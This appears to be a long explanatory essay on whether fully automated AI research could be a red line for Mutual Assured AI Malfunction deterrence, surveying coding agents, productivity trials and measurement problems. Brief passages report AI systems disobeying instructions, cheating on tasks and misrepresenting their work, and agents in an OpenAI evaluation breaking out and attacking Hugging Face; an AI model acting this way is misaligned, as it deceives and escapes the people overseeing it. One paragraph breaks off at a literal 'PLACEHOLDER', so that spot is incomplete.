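# Why automated AI research may lack a clear red line for deterrence

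## The proposal to treat automated AI research as a deterrence trigger

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing AI, including writing code, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results, and building the next model. In March 2025 three American authors proposed that states deter one another from fully automating this work by threatening sabotage. Critics reply that the activity has no clear boundary that could serve as the trigger for a threat. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about how threats work, a much older subject that supplies most of the vocabulary.

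### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making a rival expect that it will fail or do the rival more harm than good. A red line is a stated or implicit limit that triggers the threatened response when crossed. A bright line is a red line clear enough that both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it.

Schaub (2009), a scholar of coercion writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes the rival's decision as a comparison between the expected value of complying and the expected value of defying. A threat works if it pushes the second below the first. Write p for the chance that the forbidden act succeeds, G for what success would bring, C for the cost that the threat adds, and V for the value of complying. In this simplified form, deterrence holds when

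p × G − C < V.

A denial threat lowers the benefits of defiance, most obviously by reducing p, for example by arming an ally so that an invasion would probably fail. A punishment threat raises C, as when a state promises economic sanctions that would leave the invader worse off even if it won. The larger G is, the closer p must be to zero, or the higher C must be, for the inequality to hold. This matters for AI because the people who want to deter its most dangerous forms believe that G is enormous.

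### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that a state that alone possessed it might overwhelm every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, so rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

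MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds instead of retaliating after an attack. It is therefore mainly a denial strategy, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Its escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage and rises through overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to hostilities beyond AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

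Readers have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed summarizing the paper, the three authors wrote that they expect it to become the default regime, and in the paper's appendix they deny advocating attacks. Yet they also urge governments to build the regime deliberately by clarifying the escalation ladder, agreeing on inspections and keeping data centers away from cities. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the two claims are mixed together. The recommendation needs a red line more than the forecast does, because Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want to stop AI development. They want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, so that a rival who keeps to the acceptable uses has nothing to fear.

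*Superintelligence Strategy*'s leading candidate for a destabilizing AI project is an intelligence recursion, which it defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Hendrycks later described it on X as a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". The definition covers only fully autonomous research, so a laboratory whose engineers use AI to write code would be permitted, even if the AI writes a great deal of it. The paper's conclusion also leaves room for a slow recursion under human supervision, so a rival would have to judge a project's autonomy, scale and speed together.

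The case for making automated AI research the trigger, rather than, say, the training of a very large model, rests partly on how quickly it could widen a lead. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, a gap that is bearable as long as progress is gradual. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that automated its AI research could expand its research effort so sharply that it reached superintelligence before anyone closed the gap. Control over the result would also be at its weakest, since AI systems would have broad license to design their successors with minimal human oversight, and even allies would have reason for alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier companies are planning for this kind of recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on a temporary lead becoming a durable advantage, and Sam Altman, the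 head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Hendrycks also believes that a recursion would take months and that outsiders could notice and disrupt it, which would make it a practical target.

People outside deterrence theory also want a limit on automated AI research. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged them to agree "hard red lines", including strict international containment of models that improve themselves. A treaty that set such a line would also need to specify what it forbids.

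### Seven conditions for deterrence

The most systematic test of the proposal came a month after it appeared. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drew on the deterrence literature for a checklist, which he published as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence succeeds, on this account, when:

1. the rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line;
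2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. the deterring state can communicate the red line clearly;
4. the rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat;
5. the rival believes that it is willing to;
6. the threatened harm outweighs what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

The opening condition, that a state cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing the red line, is easy to overlook because familiar cases meet it automatically. Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan. The United States leaves its response to a Chinese attack ambiguous, but the implicit line is the start of a large-scale invasion, which China would have to cross in order to invade. Under MAIM, states fear a rival's dominance or an AI that escapes everyone's control, but the line is drawn at automated research, which is one way to reach those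 outcomes. The condition therefore rests on the empirical claim that no state can reach them while humans still do some of the research. Abecassis also considers moving the line back, from deploying automated researchers to developing models capable of the job, but finds that AI capabilities are not developed separately. A company that builds a better programming model has probably built a better AI researcher too, whether or not it meant to. A line around that capability would have to be broad, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that safe AI progress can continue.

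Monitoring is harder still from abroad. Even developers cannot forecast how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Capabilities also keep growing after the main training run, through further training and through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A foreign government has to follow all this through espionage. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate this objection and argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to see the activity it is threatening to respond to, but would get them only once the threat had worked. The only alternative he sees is to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which he likens to blackmail.

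Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer the problem that deterrence and verification each depend on the other. They say that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI program, and that deterrence can start with such unilateral means and verification can develop from it. This eases the problem if espionage can give a rough first indication of what a rival is doing, but not if automated AI research looks much like ordinary research from outside.

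MAIM needs common knowledge as well as an announced threat, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Each major power must be confident that another takes superintelligence seriously and will escalate against an attempt to build it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. He thinks both the definition and the threshold are far less clear for superintelligence than for a nuclear bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to a vacuous threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape a rival's expectations, but they deny that a line has to be precise and specified in advance.

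The remaining conditions concern the threat itself, and here the distinction between denial and punishment does real work. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny anything for long. Developers track a model's performance closely while they train it and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, only more slowly. He admits that this is a limited sample, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players assume about sabotage. Other writers reach the same view by a different road. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence, finds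 it implausible that threats would *Against racing to AGI* PLACEHOLDER

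## How AI research is automated by small steps through ordinary coding agents

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposes that states deter fully autonomous AI research. Laboratories are already moving toward it piece by piece, mostly by giving work to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. They also sell these agents to anyone who writes software. Critics think that automation this gradual and commercial gives a rival no obvious moment at which to strike.

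### Four stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents are strongest at designing experiments, because testing a researcher's idea mostly means writing and debugging code and preparing data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how this work changed at the company. Staff first asked chatbots for short snippets of code and pasted them into a text editor. Then they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Current agents also run code and pass hours of work on to other agents.

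Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and people have to watch for failures and step in when they occur. Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI helps with this. One example, chosen by Anthropic, involved a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

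Anthropic repeats a more informative test with every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the multiples depend heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so they do not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. Comparing models on the same task is more reliable than taking either number alone.

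Analysing results includes deciding what to try next, which Anthropic has also tested. It found 129 moments in its researchers' working sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The selection favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher went wrong. On another 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

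People keep most control over the choice of ideas, but agents have begun to contribute here too. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a group of Claude agents it had given an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not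 carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

So agents now take part in all four stages, and people are still involved in each. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from OpenAI that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and from Google that it does so for almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". The paper also notes that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. It cites Anthropic's own index, by which AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

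### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often sum up this change as the share of their code that AI writes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as McKenna (2024) reported for Fortune. The share had reached 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by Claude rose faster, from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its agent Claude Code, to more than 80% in May 2026.

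Google seems not to have published a newer figure for the share of its new code that AI generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still quoting the April figure on 21 October 2026. On the third-quarter earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, Pichai instead said that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

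These figures come from the companies that sell the tools. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) says it is nearly impossible to check Pichai's related claim that one complex code migration went six times faster than it could have a year before. The figures also measure different things. Google reports a share of new code. Anthropic's 80% covers lines that reached production and that the company can attribute to Claude. Its executives, including the finance chief quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, cite 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

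*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speedup for engineers, so a large share might go with only a small gain in output. But it allows that some versions of the measure, such as the AI-written share of merged lines, have some predictive value and may be worth tracking.

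For deterrence, AI's share of new code matters mainly because it shows how the change happened. At Anthropic it rose from a few percent to more than four-fifths in about fifteen months. A red line at half of all new code would have been easy to announce, but Google crossed that mark during 2025 in the ordinary course of business, while its engineers went on reviewing the code. Google reported each rise to investors and customers as good news. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), one commentator's account, reports that Google told investors in October to expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. That phrase is close to MAIM's proposed trigger, and a company could now use it to please its shareholders.

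### Why no single step seems to justify an attack

OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial products that automate software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Most of their customers have nothing to do with AI research. Airbnb's chief executive says that AI writes 60% of the company's code, and the head of the stockbroker Robinhood estimates about 50% at his, according to Thubron. Laboratories can also buy these tools from competitors: Google DeepMind lets some of its staff use Claude Code, according to The Decoder, citing Business Insider. A foreign intelligence service that found coding agents in an AI laboratory would therefore have found tools that ordinary companies also use.

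A red line on developing better agents would face the general-capability problem that MIRI's Abecassis raised, since models that are better at programming are also better at AI research. Two benchmarks that Anthropic cites illustrate the overlap. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a bug described in a real report, and CORE-Bench tests whether it can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect on SWE-bench in two years, and from about 20% to nearly perfect on CORE-Bench in fifteen months. These gains fit Abecassis's view, though they do not prove that one skill produced the other. Anthropic's own test of research ability, making training code run faster, is also essentially a programming exercise.

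AI research can therefore become automated without a separate project to mark the change, whereas a uranium plant or a missile test has a site and a purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which adopts Abecassis's conditions for deterrence, suggests training a model that reaches an advanced level of cyber ability as one possible red line. A general model could also cross that line as a by-product of its training. The vocabulary is imprecise too. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubted that "self-improvement" has a definite meaning, because "any kind of AI includes some intelligence and a compiler optimization".

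Wildeford and Delaney think that MAIM has a "salami slicing problem", meaning that a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can tolerate a rival's warheads and still know when to retaliate, because a launch is unmistakable, but AI development has no such event. Wildeford and Delaney ask what level China should treat as too much if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence. Abecassis points out that the problem is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. He expects the speedup that the best models give AI researchers to increase smoothly, with no jump for a rival to react to.

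A small example shows how this can defeat a threat. Suppose that a rival's advance to full automation would in the end do a state 1,000 units of harm, and that sabotage, including the risk of escalation, would cost that state 100. If the rival made the whole advance at once, the state would respond. Now let the rival advance in 24 equal monthly steps, each of which does about 42 units of harm. A state that responds only if the harm of the latest step exceeds the cost of responding compares 42 with 100 in the first month and does nothing. It makes the same comparison in the second month, and again in the twenty-fourth, by which time it has suffered the whole 1,000. With total harm H, n equal steps and a response cost of K, the state never responds if

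H / n ≤ K.

Here a rival that divides the advance into ten or more steps has nothing to fear.

Such a state looks foolish, but adding up the steps would not tell it when to strike. The running total passes 100 in the third month, when it reaches 125, but a strike then cannot undo the three steps already taken. Its value depends on what it prevents. If sabotage could end the project for good, it would prevent the remaining 875 units and be well worth doing. It would have been worth even more before the first step, so on this logic the state has no reason to wait for any line and should attack ordinary AI development today. That contradicts MAIM's promise that acceptable projects are safe.

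If sabotage only delays a project, as Abecassis believes, the step-by-step rule no longer looks foolish. A strike that delays the rival by one month prevents one step, which is worth 42 units to the striking state, but the state loses 100 units by striking. The strike would have to delay the rival by at least three months to be worthwhile. A state that can cause only short delays therefore weighs a small harm against a large loss each time, even if it sees clearly where the steps lead.

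The example assumes equal steps, which favors the objection. If automated research speeds up further research, later steps should be larger than earlier ones, and one would eventually be large enough to trigger a response, but only after considerable harm. Suppose the first step does 10 units of harm and each later one does 20% more than the last. The state then responds at the fourteenth step, which does about 107 units, after the first thirteen have already done about 485.

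Not all of the steps have been small. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks from its staff, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A government tracking that rate month by month might well have been alarmed, but it could not have done so, because Anthropic published the figure afterwards and by choice. Chan and colleagues warn in their September paper that substantial automation could take place inside companies with no outward sign, because developers use their best systems internally first. A state deciding whether to respond may therefore mistake a large step for a small one, or not see it at all.

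### Whether full autonomy is a distinct endpoint

MAIM's defenders can answer that none of this applies to fully autonomous research. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define its red line precisely, as Abecassis notes, but one of its authors, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, named fully automated research by thousands of AI systems as one such line and called it an application of AI. This is a good answer to the general-capability problem, because a line around a use does not require anyone to stop improving or selling coding models, only to refrain from running them in a closed loop on AI research.

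An observer would have to recognise this application by its scale and the absence of people. Scale by itself is of little help. Staff at leading companies already hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on a batch of cyber evaluations, and that some of them broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face. An observer who counted agents would have had trouble telling that exercise from the start of a recursion. The September paper also advises states to clarify whether they would deter "scale-ups of automated AI R&D". The phrase usefully names an activity that consumes a great deal of computing power, but a scale-up can be any size.

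A laboratory can stay formally below a red line for fully autonomous research, with almost no loss of speed, by keeping one person involved. If its agents propose experiments, run them for 24 hours, interpret the results and draw up the next batch, a researcher who then spends ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan lengthens the cycle by about 0.7%.

Nobody has shown that a laboratory works this way, but the division of labour has been moving in that direction. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Pichai's description of the code as "AI-generated & approved by engineers". *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) reports that Google's engineers increasingly direct systems that carry out complex tasks with minimal intervention. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged.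 When the company applied it to past changes, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

Human approval takes little time only if the approver checks little. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its agents produce more code. People who really check the agents' work slow them down, perhaps a great deal, and a laboratory that kept such people in place would be some way from a recursion in substance as well as in form. How much the remaining human tasks slow research is a separate question, but if they slow it a lot, the laboratory gains a lot of speed by letting the checks thin out, and the jump comes when approval turns into a formality. The organisation chart, the number of staff and the official procedure may all stay the same at that point, so a laboratory could reach MAIM's endpoint without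 a rival seeing any change.

The change need not involve deceit. In the March paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues write that automation could weaken oversight if researchers lose their detailed understanding of code they no longer work on, if staff instruct agents without supervising them, or if time pressure makes people careless. A laboratory could gradually cross the line this way without anyone deciding to, which is a problem for a threat meant to influence decisions.

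A state could redefine the red line to require meaningful human involvement. The March paper says governments may need to decide whether to mandate minimum levels of it. A domestic regulator with access to a company's records could try to enforce this requirement, for example by checking how researchers spend their time and which decisions they leave to AI. A rival government would have to learn this through espionage, and the laboratory would have an incentive to claim that the people approving the AI's work review it carefully.

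Even with diligent people in charge, a state might reach the feared outcome without crossing the red line. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and it thinks the evidence points that way. It suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic is an interested party, no measurements support those multiples, and the company expects bottlenecks such as code review to slow progress. But if the forecast is even roughly right, one state could build a commanding lead with people in charge throughout. That would violate Abecassis's opening condition, that a rival cannot reach the unwanted outcome without crossing the red line.

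## Experiments on how much AI speeds up programming

A state could threaten to respond once AI makes a rival's research a certain number of times faster, such as two or ten, regardless of how many people remain in charge or what they approve. This threshold would be closer to what rivals fear, which is a sudden widening of the lead. But someone would have to measure how much faster the work gets done with AI than without it. Researchers have tried hardest to measure this for programming, and their results range from a slowdown to a seventeenfold gain, depending on what they count.

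Programming speed is several steps away from the outcome that matters for deterrence. AI may shorten the time a programmer needs for a task, which may let a team merge more code into its shared codebase. More merged code may lead to more released software, and in an AI laboratory better software may lead to better models. Each step depends on work that AI may not have sped up, so a gain in programming speed can shrink or disappear along the way.

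### Timing developers with and without AI

Early experiments used small, assigned tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported a 56% gain from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as one types, in a trial where programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible with or without it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied whether such gains carry over to real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had helped to build for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

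The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked about 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning specialists 38%.

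Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to small or unfamiliar codebases, or to later tools.

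The choice of measure also mattered in the trial. With AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have suggested a large gain. Becker and colleagues avoided mistaking longer code for faster work by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and timing them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result is clearly different from zero. For the returning developers, the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, so they may have worked anywhere from 0.92 to 1.61 times as fast with AI.

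METR does not trust even these figures, because the experiment requires developers to do half their work without AI, and more of them refused to take part. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI cuts 70 of them to 54 minutes and the other 30 to 12 minutes. If she submits only the 70, the trial will show a saving of 10%, although AI would cut her total from 100 hours to 69. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup. The evidence for this is good for the withheld tasks, since the developers explained why they withheld them. It is weaker for the people who stayed away. Optimism about AI does not prove that they gain more from it, as the 2025 developers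 were optimistic and were slower with AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which would limit the bias but leave its size unknown.

Measuring task times also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long either job had taken. Others abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

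### Why people misjudge their own speedup

Surveying developers is much easier than timing them, and Chan and colleagues count staff surveys among the most straightforward measures for a company to collect. But the 2025 trial shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. They had a fair sense of which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They may have misjudged AI's effect because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

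People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work, which is the gain that matters. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

AI can speed up people's work by more than it raises the value of that work, because it changes what they choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours of her week on her usual work, without AI, and the other ten using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, a threefold speedup. But she would never have spent 90 hours on a dashboard. If it is worth as much to her team as 15 hours of her usual work, her week was worth 45 hours of usual work, only an eighth more than without AI.

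Value is closer to what a rival should care about, but it is harder to judge. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR was timing its developers and finding them slower with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason for caution. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

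### Three speedups at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of finished work, which do not depend on anyone's memory, from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each of them merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of when each developer used AI tools.

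Whether AI had doubled the company's pace by April 2026 depends on which of three reasonable measures one prefers:

| Measure | Speedup |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 |
| Pull requests per developer, counting only the rise linked to that developer's use of AI | 1.46 |

The total measures what the company produces, which is what a competitor would worry about. But it rises when the company hires, and the figures here imply that about 50% more developers were submitting code. Dividing by the number of active developers removes that effect and gives 44.3 pull requests per developer each month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. That increase still includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as pressure from management. For the lowest figure, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their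 own earlier output and subtracted the changes that affected all developers in the same month. This is the most careful estimate of AI's effect, but it may be too low. If AI helped everyone at once, for instance through a better model, the method would treat part of that gain as a general trend.

The same team in the same month was above a red line set at double speed on two measures and well below it on the third, without anyone cheating. The result also depends on when the team is measured. Developers submitted about 12% more when they began to use AI and reached double their earlier rate only after about nine months of use, so a team could cross the line without adopting anything new.

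He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The company was a favourable place for AI because it set no limit on spending for tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the rise was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits the slowdown that METR measured on mature projects.

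Part of the gain also came from lighter checking. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the company passed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers reversed changes at the same rate as before, so quality did not collapse, though that rate would miss flaws that take longer to surface. A laboratory that met a similar target in the same way would be reducing human approval to a formality, and its count of merged code would show only higher productivity.

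### From code to released software

The next step is releasing the code to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

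| What developers produced | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits thus led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link: people still have to review changes, fit them together and decide what to release, and extra code cannot replace that effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

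A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y the output of that stage. Set X and H to 1 at the start and, purely for illustration, give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25 the usual economic formula is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

In a model where output depends on both code and human work, tripling the amount of code while human work stays the same raises output by about 24%. Unlimited code raises it by only about 26%. Beyond a tripling, then, even enormous gains in writing code barely affect output until AI also takes over some of the human work.

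The gain may disappear after the software is released. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications overall in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. They cannot tell whether the extra applications were poor or whether users were slow to find them.

These figures may understate how much AI helps AI laboratories. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies use only internally, and a researcher who writes code for an experiment can use it the same day, without releasing it to customers. But laboratories also depend on people for other stages, such as deciding which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results.

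### From code to better AI models

For the step from code to better models there are estimates but no comparable experiment. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In his simplest model a researcher's output then grows by M^β, where M is the growth in code and β the share of time spent coding, so that

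8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

AI progress also depends on computing power, which AI tools do not increase by themselves. Kwa borrows an estimate that progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. On these assumptions, a laboratory that merges eight times as much code has researchers who are 2.8 times as productive and makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. It would need researchers 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. How tightly computing power limits progress is disputed.

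Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with him. His starting figure also counts lines of code, and AI tends to write longer code for the same job. He uses an estimate from METR's first trial, which he calls sketchy, that AI code is 1.83 times as long. If that is right, the real growth in code is about 4.4 times, and researchers become only 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive in the version of his model that separates routine from important code.

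He also rejects the idea that Anthropic has a weak link as severe as the one in the GitHub data. With an elasticity of 0.3, eight times as much code would mean that AI had made coding about 114 times faster and that researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Either research at a laboratory differs from public software projects, or much of the extra code is of little use. Outsiders cannot use the number of merged lines to tell which explanation is right.

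### Faster than what?

Measuring a speedup requires a comparison with work done without AI, which is becoming rare. METR had this problem when developers refused to work without AI, and it expects trials to grow more expensive as unaided work takes relatively longer. Even developers who agreed to work without AI might be somewhat out of practice, which would make AI look more useful than it did when they regularly worked without it.

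Studies based on records have the same problem. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because many developers who seem not to use AI probably use it privately. This method works as long as most developers in the earlier year worked without AI. Once the comparison group also relies on AI, the method will measure only how much the tools improved over the year.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was used in about 90% of pull requests by the end. Their basic model estimated an average gain of 42% from adopting AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, estimated gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

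A red line at "AI makes research twice as fast" therefore leaves open which work counts, how to measure it and what to compare it with. Two governments could read the same complete records and honestly disagree about whether a rival had crossed it. A state could settle this in advance by naming one measure, such as merged pull requests per researcher compared with 2024. But the rival could stay under the limit by bundling changes into larger pull requests, and the measure would be only loosely related to the pace of AI progress. A state could instead watch how fast the rival's models improve, which outsiders can partly see, but it would not know how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from more chips and staff.

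Setting the line at a large multiple is a better answer. If the line is at ten times, it does not matter today whether the true speedup is 1.5 or 3. But the measures can diverge further as the gains grow. The GitHub developers' lines of code had risen more than tenfold while their releases had risen by less than a third. The measures might converge again once AI had taken over every human stage, but by then the rival would have completed the automation that the threat was supposed to prevent.

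The state making the threat would also have to base its judgment on whatever its spies could steal, whereas He and colleagues had the company's cooperation and 28 months of its internal records.

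## How laboratories gauge the automation of their own research

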